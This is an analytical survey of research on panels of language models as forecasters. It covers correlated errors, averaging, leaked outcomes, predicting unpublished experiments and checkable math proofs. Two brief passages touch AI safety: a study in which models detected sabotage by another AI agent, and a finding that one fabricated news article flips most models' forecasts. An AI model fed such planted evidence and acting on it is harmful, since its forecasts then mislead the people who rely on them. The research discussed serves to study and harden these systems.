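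The top ten bots also had models in common. When Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers, each of the ten highest-scoring respondents outside its own staff reported using GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series for the final forecast, and nine used GPT-5.4. Their bots differed in how they searched for information and combined repeated forecasts, but a flaw in GPT-5.4 could have affected almost all of them. The maker of one of the team's bots included xAI's Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models.

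Specialised systems are also more accurate than a plain model with a search tool. Metaculus ran its own bots on a variety of models with one standard prompt, and the best finished 18th in spring. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Five ordinary chatbots are therefore unlikely to match the accuracy of the top bot team.

### Panels that discuss their answers

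The professionals on Metaculus could learn from one another, but the bots made their forecasts separately. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested whether discussion helps models too. They used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Each of the three models first gave its own answer and a short reason for it. They then exchanged brief messages in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds to try to reach a consensus. In most experiments, each model also gave a private answer afterwards, which could differ from the consensus. The researchers compared the consensus with the average of the three original answers.

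In the first experiment, the models used a photograph to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. The correct numbers ranged from 38 to 589. The average of the original estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the consensus after discussion by a factor of about 2.5. The estimates improved less when the models saw one another's numbers without discussing them. Discussion also improved the models' judgements of machine-learning papers, measured against human reviewers' decisions, and helped them detect sabotage by another AI agent.

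In the last experiment, the models forecast the 2026 men's football World Cup. They predicted the 12 group winners before the group stage and the winners of the knockout matches before each knockout round, 44 results in all. The consensus had a better Brier score than the average of the separate forecasts, but 44 results from one tournament is only slightly more data than Schoenegger and colleagues had in 2024.

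Some of the paper's p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The smallest, around 10⁻⁸³, come from comparing thousands of random subsamples of the same answers, and drawing more subsamples would shrink them further without adding any data. The jar experiment used only 14 photographs. More informative tests compared each group's consensus with the average of its original answers, and these also favoured discussion, by a modest amount.

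Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, which fits Fortuna and Bertalanič's finding that copies' estimates converge without becoming more accurate.

After models discuss a question, their level of agreement is no longer informative, even when the discussion improves the final answer. In the experiment on machine-learning papers, every group reached a consensus, so unanimity after discussion could not distinguish easy papers from difficult ones. Agreement therefore has to be measured from the models' separate forecasts before the discussion, even if the final probability comes from the discussion.

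## How much agreement among forecasting models says about the outcome

Tournaments score a panel's combined forecast and ignore how closely its members agree. Five models that all forecast 80% get the same score as five that forecast 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, because both panels average 80%. If the first panel's members tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that their forecast is more trustworthy.

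In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated on 568 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025. Spiro used the *signed error*, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome. A forecast of 70% has a signed error of −0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs, an average of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and that consulting all three is barely better than consulting one.

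### The outcome is part of both errors

Two forecasters who know nothing and have nothing in common would score even higher than 0.77. Suppose each of them says 50% plus or minus some random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The noise is independent, but both errors subtract the same outcome. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.04, so:

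correlation of signed errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

If error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), two forecasters' errors are nearly always both negative when the event happens and both positive when it does not. This makes their errors look closely related regardless of how they made their forecasts.

Spiro's other figures suggest that the models often disagreed. The difference between two models' signed errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels. The published Brier scores, average errors and correlations therefore imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (root mean square), compared with the 28 points by which the two ignorant forecasters would differ.

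Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. Those human figures probably come from a different measure or kind of question, because two people guessing around 50% would also score 0.86 on Spiro's measure. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

One way to avoid the problem is to split the questions by outcome and correlate the forecasts within each group. Among questions that resolved "no", the outcome is always 0, so two models' errors correlate only if both gave high probabilities to the same questions. For the ignorant forecasters, the correlation would be zero.

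Another way is to correlate forecasters' right/wrong records, as Liu did, counting a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 50%. Two ignorant forecasters score zero on this measure too, but only if they guess "yes" and "no" independently. If both always say "no" because the events are rare, they are both wrong whenever one happens and right otherwise, so their records correlate perfectly.

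Squared errors have a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, without web search. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.62 for those that resolved after June 2025. The researchers suggest that on unfamiliar events the models all hedged towards the same base rate (how often such events happen). That alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.62. The less common answer came up on about 32% of the later questions, and two forecasters who knew only the base rate and stayed near it, with independent noise of 0.1, would have squared errors correlated at about 0.77.

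*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared right/wrong records on 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those levels, ten runs of one model are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to 2.2. These figures may be too high if most of the questions had the same answer.

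### What averaging gains from disagreement

The *ambiguity decomposition*, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the 1990s, shows exactly how much a panel gains by averaging its forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the panel's mean. Suppose two models' forecasts are 60% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast is 75%, and each forecast is 0.15 away from it, so the spread is 0.0225. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, which equals the mean forecast's squared error, (1 − 0.75)².

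If the event does not happen, the members' average error is 0.585 and the mean forecast's error is 0.5625. The gain is still 0.0225, because the spread does not depend on the outcome. The spread measures how much better the mean forecast is than a typical member, but not how close the mean forecast is to the truth.

Applied to Spiro's figures, the formula implies that the mean of the three models' forecasts would have scored better than the best single model, which contradicts the claim that three models are barely better than one. The models' average Brier score was 0.175, and the differences between their forecasts imply a spread of about 0.026, so the mean forecast would have scored about 0.150. Claude, the best of the three, scored 0.161.

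Other panels gain much less from averaging. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their average forecast had only about 0.9% less error than the typical model's. The models agreed closely, but they did not necessarily share a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate as the bookmakers' odds, although it could search the web and may have found those odds.

Even a single model's forecasts can vary somewhat from run to run. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.142.

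### Choosing models that differ

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, asked which forecasts to average if you can use only five per question. They tested this on 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025, with five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. They scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models with at most three from any one model.

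The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and looked for the best combination without it. Removing Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other models could easily replace either. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

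They measured those differences by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. It doesn't use outcomes, so it avoids the problem with signed errors. But it can be just as low when two models share a mistake as when both are right.

The paper reports that the best team never took all its forecasts from one model, but the limit of three per model ruled that out. Grok's contribution is also small, since an extra 1.7 points is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 70.8% instead of 70%. Grok's lead could be luck, because the researchers calculated no confidence intervals and picked the best of 101 teams on the same 113 questions they used to score it.

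*Two Heads Are Better Than One* tested 1,121 pairs of models in 16 groups on ForecastBench, where both members of each pair were less accurate than the best model in their group. In 11 groups, at least one pair did as well as the best model when the researchers combined the two forecasts using weights learned from other questions. But they found these pairs by looking at the test results. A pair picked at random would have matched the best model 28% of the time with learned weights and 6% of the time with a simple average. Panels of three to five models were not consistently better.

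The measured performance of the learned weights may also be inflated because the researchers split the data at random by subquestion. "Will it rain in both cities?" could be in the training half while "Will it rain in City A but not in City B?" was in the test half.

A change to the panel usually changes the members' average error as well as the spread, so Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against concluding from the ambiguity decomposition that adding a model with unusual forecasts always helps. If the model that forecast 90% in the earlier example had forecast 30%, the spread would still be 0.0225, but the average forecast for an event that happened would be 45% instead of 75%.

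### Agreement from leaked outcomes

Most of these results come from backtests, in which models may reproduce an outcome from their training data instead of predicting it. Models that reproduce the same outcome will agree and be right, which makes agreement look more reliable than it will be on new questions. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 100 questions, takes the correct answers to 40 of them from training data, and predicts 70% of the other 60 correctly. Its accuracy on all 100 is 82%, which overstates its 70% accuracy at forecasting.

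Spiro tried to remove leaks by dropping the 154 questions on which all three models were within five percentage points of the truth. The correlation on the remaining 414 was almost the same, at 0.78. But this filter removes confident unanimous answers when they are right and keeps them when they are wrong, so the remaining questions can't show how often such answers are right. Some of the dropped questions were probably easy rather than leaked. The published scores also don't quite fit the filter, because every squared error on the dropped questions should be below 0.0025, but the Brier scores imply an average of about 0.024 for GPT-4o and Claude.

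Douven measured how much leaks of outcomes into training data matter, using 15 models without web access and 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 44% of those that resolved later. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 51%. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than the average forecast of ten larger commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was 9%.

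On those 94 questions, the average of all 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A combiner trained on earlier questions reduced this to 0.241. Douven argues that the combiner used differences between the models' errors. But always saying 50% would have achieved most of this improvement, so the combiner may mainly have corrected overconfidence.

Leaks can also hide shared mistakes. If one model has memorized an outcome and another hasn't, their errors will differ for a reason that won't apply to future events. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found a lower correlation on older questions. Their later questions may contain leaks too, because three of the four Claude models had training cutoffs after June 2025.

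Answers can leak even when every question dates from after the stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, one of which is the choice of questions. A 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" among questions that had resolved by January 2024. The question could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes, and every model in a panel could deduce this if it had the date of the test. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

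Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model's stated knowledge cutoff can also be wrong. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge extended to November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They could not rule out a guess, since newspaper articles from October had discussed a possible visit.

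### Agreement from shared evidence

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet prevents the answers from leaking to the models, but the models may all draw on the same news. If five models rely on one report, and such reports are wrong 20% of the time, their unanimous answer will be wrong about 20% of the time.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three AI agents performed a related task, determining how prediction-market questions should resolve. The correlations between their right/wrong records ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When the agents failed together, it was usually because the evidence they had found was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that a single false news article reversed most opposing forecasts on every model they tested.

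Choosing models from different companies doesn't protect against errors in the evidence they share. Aitchison and colleagues collected research in advance and seem to have given all five models the same notes. If so, Grok differed from the others in how it interpreted the evidence, and an error in the notes could have skewed all five models' forecasts.

Giving each model different evidence may help. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, this prevents herding and leads agents to revise more substantially. The survey recommends reporting both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. A user could then see whether five forecasts of 80% are based on five articles or one.

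### Accuracy at each level of agreement

A user can't work out from any of these correlations how likely an agreed forecast is to be right. Estimating that requires the count in step two of the proposal, using forecasts made before the outcomes. No well-known study seems to include such a count for yes/no questions and models from different companies.

*When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) is the closest study. It covers price changes over about three months for 232 assets, mostly shares. Gemini models made the forecasts using seven sets of instructions, each with a different way of analysing investments. Ramdowar, who founded the company behind the system, compared 928 archived forecasts with what happened. The table groups the forecasts by how much the seven answers differed, and compares the panel with a rule that always predicts no change in price.

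| Disagreement | Panel's average error (percentage points) | Average error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The panel's seven answers were closer together for assets with stable prices, which are easier for anyone to forecast. The panel's errors were half as large when its members agreed most closely, but the simple rule's errors fell just as much, so the smaller errors are weak evidence for trusting agreement.

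Agreement on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat was no more useful. When at least six of the seven agreed, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 54% for the most common answer when fewer agreed. This panel was a poor test of agreement because it was no more accurate overall than the simple rule. A panel that beat the rule might do better when its members agree.

Yes/no questions have the same problem. Five models that each give a 1% chance of a coup in Switzerland next month will almost certainly be right to expect none, but so will anyone who knows how rare coups are. A useful table would therefore compare panels that give about the same average probability but differ in spread. It would also include a simple baseline, such as how often similar events have happened before. Part of it might look like this, with invented numbers:

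| Average forecast | Standard deviation of forecasts | Questions | Events that happened | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | Under 5 points | 200 | 89% | 70% |
| 80–90% | 5–15 points | 200 | 84% | 71% |
| 80–90% | Over 15 points | 200 | 74% | 69% |

Agreement is informative in this example because the event happens more often when the models' forecasts are close together, even though the average forecast and the baseline are about the same in every row. If the last column had also fallen from 89% to 74%, agreement might only be a sign of easier questions, as it was for Ramdowar.

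Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 200 questions per row. Five ranges of probability with three levels of spread would need 3,000 questions, which ForecastBench issues in about three months. Filling every row would take longer, because some rows, such as those for close agreement near 50%, would fill slowly. Those rows may be especially valuable, since *TimeSeek* (2026), which compared ten models with prediction markets, found that disagreement was more informative when the market was uncertain.

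ForecastBench's records could probably provide a first version. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found groups of 7 to 18 models that had all answered more than 1,000 of the same subquestions. Anyone using these records would have to leave out forecasts by models that had seen a market price, and count subquestions about the same event together.

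## Predicting experiments whose results arrive later

Predicting the results of unreported experiments falls between forecasting news and judging claims that nobody can check. The questions are scientific, a measurement settles them, and there is usually no market price for the models to copy. Until the results are reported, they can't appear in a model's training data or in search results.

Biologists have long used this delay to test prediction methods. In a contest called CASP, as *Science Prediction Universe* recounts, the organisers withhold measured protein structures until research groups have submitted their predictions. The same design for a panel of AI models would have four steps:

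1. Collect studies that have a public plan but no results (*preregistered* studies), or experiments that a laboratory agrees to keep private. Write the questions from the plan and cover every outcome it lists, because the eventual paper may leave some out.
2. Put each question to each model separately, and seal the answers by storing them with a timestamp where nobody can change them.
3. Wait for the results. Then search for earlier traces of them, such as press releases, and drop any study whose outcome was already public.
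4. Score the answers under rules fixed in advance, and count how often the consensus was right at each agreement level. Do the same for a simple baseline.

No published study seems to have taken all four steps with a panel of different models, but several have taken some of them.

### Recognising a result is easier than predicting it

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, and the test-taker had to pick the original. The researchers counted the version to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice. Across 200 abstracts, 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Even the experts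 who rated their knowledge of the topic highest reached 66.2%.

Abstracts that were difficult for one model also tended to be difficult for another. The rank correlation of difficulty was 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the human experts. A second model's predictions therefore repeat much of the information in the first's, but a human expert's may add new information.

Choosing between two abstracts is easier than open prediction, because the true result is on the page and guessing is right half the time. Journals also favour positive findings, so the models may have scored better by preferring the abstract with the positive result. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the altered sentences, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests the models did use the background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed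 text also excelled at BrainBench, so success may depend more on statistical patterns in scientific writing than on reasoning like a neuroscientist's.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. But their main check could easily have missed memorisation, since it gave similar readings for texts known to be in a model's training data and texts known not to be. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which is somewhat more reassuring.

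*SciPredict* tested 15 models (up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology. The models scored between 14% and 26% overall, and human experts scored about 20%. Accuracy depended on the question format, and generally fell from multiple-choice to free-form to numerical questions. The models' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. The experts were much better at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged most predictable. The models also did better on questions the experts had judged predictable, so expert ratings might be a useful supplement to the level of agreement among models.

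Also in 2024, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how such people would respond in each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

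The later journal version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so results leaking into that data are unlikely to explain it. The correlation was lower for 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", where GPT-4 did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated effect sizes. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, since doubling every prediction would leave the 0.85 figure unchanged.

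### Predictions made without access to the results

The clinical trial contest in *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the sealed design. Entrants predict, for example, whether a drug will do significantly better than a placebo, and they must submit before a three-month window opens. Only trials whose first public results appear during the window count. Software searches the web and medical databases for earlier traces of the results. When the researchers checked 50 trials by hand, they found possible earlier evidence for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

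On two earlier sets of trials, simple statistical models did about as well as the language models and sometimes better, so step four includes a baseline. The contest can't score trials that never report results, so if failed trials report less often than successful ones, its scored questions will over-represent successes.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked how large each effect would be. The models had no web access, and their stated training cutoffs came before the first public results, but the test is still a backtest because it depends on those cutoffs being right. No model reported recalling a result from the studies Vivalt kept, although the models did recall some from studies she had excluded because findings were already public.

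The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, and its mean squared error was 0.021. Always predicting no effect would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and always predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. Four of the five other models had mean squared errors between 0.022 and 0.024 on the same questions, but models can be similarly accurate without making the same mistakes.

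Preregistration did not remove selective reporting. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 remained after matching and screening, mostly because Vivalt could not connect the others to a single number in the paper. The results include few negative effects, and we don't know how well the models would have predicted outcomes that the papers left out.

Replications also provide answers that arrive later. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 77%. If the score treats replication as the positive result, predicting that every study would replicate gives 78%. The outcomes were already known, so the models may have seen them.

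*Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a larger test, a public contest that the Center for Open Science ran for automated methods. Teams estimated the probability that each published claim would replicate.

| Round | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat always saying 50% | Replication rate, top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
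| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The teams received the first round's outcomes to train on before the second round. Calibration got worse in the third round, which drew on health behaviour research instead of the earlier mix of social science. Claims given the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted, though forty-one claims are too few to be sure why. The table also overstates the teams' performance, because it uses each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known.

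### AI researchers who agreed and were wrong

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had five specialists predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Across 45 pairs of ideas, the majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than chance would produce, since five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

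GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of the full set of 1,585 pairs without special training and 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed separately each time would therefore score 25%, though they describe 52% as no better than guessing.

Each test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Published papers usually report that the new method won, but the trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. On a small set of unpublished ideas, it was 63.6% accurate, so the published pairs may still have been easier. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes 11,488 pairs, which would be enough to measure a panel's accuracy at each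 level of agreement.

### Laboratory results and shared assumptions

*Science Prediction Universe* has the best evidence on agreement between different models. It tested twelve models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on 100 tasks from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. Each task asked for a ranking, such as which chemical additives would give the highest yield. Each ranking was scored by its rank correlation with the measured results, where 1 is perfect and random rankings average 0.

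On the public tasks, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the measurements but 0.52 with each other. If the models' errors were independent, the correlation between two models would be only about 0.11 (0.33²). Measurement noise could explain the gap only if it made up about four-fifths of the variation in the measurements. The models must therefore share assumptions that the experiments don't support. One is that results rise or fall steadily with temperature, concentration or composition. The models' rankings followed this pattern more closely than the real results did.

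Averaging the rankings raised the score by 0.081, but averaging any number of such models could not raise it much above 0.46 (0.33/√0.52).

Agreement still carried some information, correlating at 0.56 with the average score across tasks. Part of that correlation is automatic, because models that give very different rankings can't all be right. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. On one cancer task, eleven configurations correlated at 0.90 with each other but averaged only 0.27 against the measurements. On another task, ranking six copper–gold electrodes, seven configurations gave the same order and four gave its exact reverse. Both orders were essentially unrelated to the measured one. The configuration that gave a different order, using GLM-5.3, scored 0.54.

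The researchers chose most public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's pilot scores, and avoided comparisons that follow a simple trend. This probably makes shared mistakes more common than in ordinary laboratory work. Leaked results would make them less common. The models could search the web, and they disclosed some recollection of results in 42% of their reports.

The private tasks avoid both problems, because no model could have seen the results and the researchers didn't use model scores to choose the experiments. In one task, all thirteen configurations ranked ten battery electrolytes by conductivity and scored between 0.89 and 0.95. In another, twelve of them ranked eight electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand. They scored between −0.55 and 0.07, with an average of −0.35. If their mistakes had been independent, the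 average would have been close to zero, so the models probably made the same mistake about what determines that range. A panel's record on one property of a substance may be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

### When the experiment is wrong

A correct consensus can still lose to a misleading experiment. If the consensus on a yes/no question is right with probability c, and the experiment gives the true answer with probability v, they match with probability

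P(match) = cv + (1 − c)(1 − v)

| Consensus is right | Matches experiments that are right 90% of the time | Matches experiments that are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% |

A perfect panel would appear wrong on 10% of questions in the second column. As with a faulty answer key, the noise would look like a shared-error floor, in this case 0.10.

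Noise also makes high reliability much harder to establish. Without it, 60 unanimous answers with no mistakes would rule out an error rate of 5%. If the experiments are right 90% of the time, ruling out that error rate means distinguishing a 90% match rate from 86%, which takes more than 400 unanimous answers.

A panel's measured error rate can depend on whether it predicts an effect or no effect. A replication with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so even a panel that correctly predicts such effects will match only about 80% of the results. If there is no effect, the usual 5% significance threshold gives a 95% chance of a correct negative result. Positive and negative predictions therefore need separate counts.

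The definition of success matters even more. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compared thirteen ways of judging whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A panel that always predicted success could therefore be right anywhere from 29% to 75% of the time on the same experiments, depending on the definition used.

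If researchers know how noisy the outcomes are, they can correct for it. For numerical forecasts, Vivalt subtracted the sampling variance of each reported effect from the squared error. On the questions where the variance was available, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.015 after this correction. In *TasteVal* (2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, and the researchers measured the noise more directly by re-running 24 of the experiments nine times each. They calculated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211 on their scale, about a third of the 0.608 error from repeating the previous score.

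For yes/no questions, rearranging the formula gives c = (match rate + v − 1)/(2v − 1). If the consensus matches 82% of experimental results and the experiments are right 90% of the time, then c is 90%. If v could be anywhere from 88% to 92%, c could be anywhere from 92% down to 88%. This range doesn't include sampling error from the choice of questions.

Repeating an experiment reduces the noise in its results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes projects in which many laboratories replicate one study under the same protocol. If three laboratories are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. But a flaw in the protocol could make all three wrong.

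Repeating only the experiments that contradicted the panel would save money but inflate the panel's record, because lucky matches would never be retested. If experiments are right 90% of the time, a panel that is right on 60% of questions would appear to be right on 67%. Repeating a random sample of all the experiments avoids this problem.

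## Hard problems whose answers can be checked

The hardest questions with dependable answers come from mathematics and computer science. A valid proof settles a question permanently, whereas experiments can mislead, and proofs, programs and mathematical objects are often far easier to check than to find.

Three mathematicians, Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum, conjectured that a certain measure of a convex shape's surface is below 2 in any number of dimensions. (The measure gives less weight to parts far from the centre.) ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, showed that this is false, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, describe. For a cube with sides of length 2a in d dimensions, the measure is

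2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d − 1)

where erf is a function built into most spreadsheets. A nine-dimensional cube with a = 2.4 gives 2.01. Finding a counterexample took insight, but checking this one takes a minute.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. No single object can settle such a problem, but Lean makes many of these proofs easy to check too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A computer can check every step, though nobody will read all the lines.

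Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the question people meant to ask. Khaitan and colleagues left a condition out of one conjecture, and the model "disproved" it by setting a parameter to zero, which made the central equation always true. Their Lean proofs for some harder problems also assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express.

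### How many conjectures one model expected to settle

Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to pick conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that turned out to be already solved and five with faulty or unclear statements.

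The model's average stated chance on the other 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance. Someone who knew the overall success rate and gave every problem a 10% chance would have scored 0.093. Part of the overconfidence probably arose because the model listed only the problems it thought most promising, which would include many it had overrated.

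The model ranked the problems better than it estimated their probabilities of being solved. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one. But there were only nine successes, and five came from two groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, on a slightly larger set of problems, the 95% interval ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also did not hold effort per problem constant, so the model may have tried harder where it expected to succeed.

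This study measures one model's confidence in its own ability, so it can't show how far to trust agreement between models. A model could be nearly certain that a conjecture is true and still be unlikely to prove it. To test consensus on the same list, researchers would have to ask several models beforehand whether each conjecture is true.

### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not yet published. The systems submit ordinary written proofs. After an informal round in February 2026, the organisers found some AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

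For the third batch, in October, thirty experts met for two days to grade anonymised answers to ten problems, as First Proof (2026) reports. A wrong answer could earn a negative score, while a blank one earned zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems on which each system averaged at least 0.5 for correctness, the threshold for a pass:

| System | Main model | Problems passed |
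|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof introduced the penalty to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. A similar penalty could help panels, because agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if models that would otherwise guess give no answer.

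ProofCouncil is something like a panel. In an earlier round, its main model could consult a "council" of models from other companies when it was stuck (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). But its October run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, so the extra computing may explain its lead better than the mix of models does.

At least one of the five systems solved each problem, so the five never all made the same mistake. But with only ten problems, the true rate of mistakes shared by all five could still be as high as 26%. The pass counts also don't show whether the systems that failed a problem made the same mistake. First Proof has released the solutions and the experts' reports, which someone could use to compare the errors.

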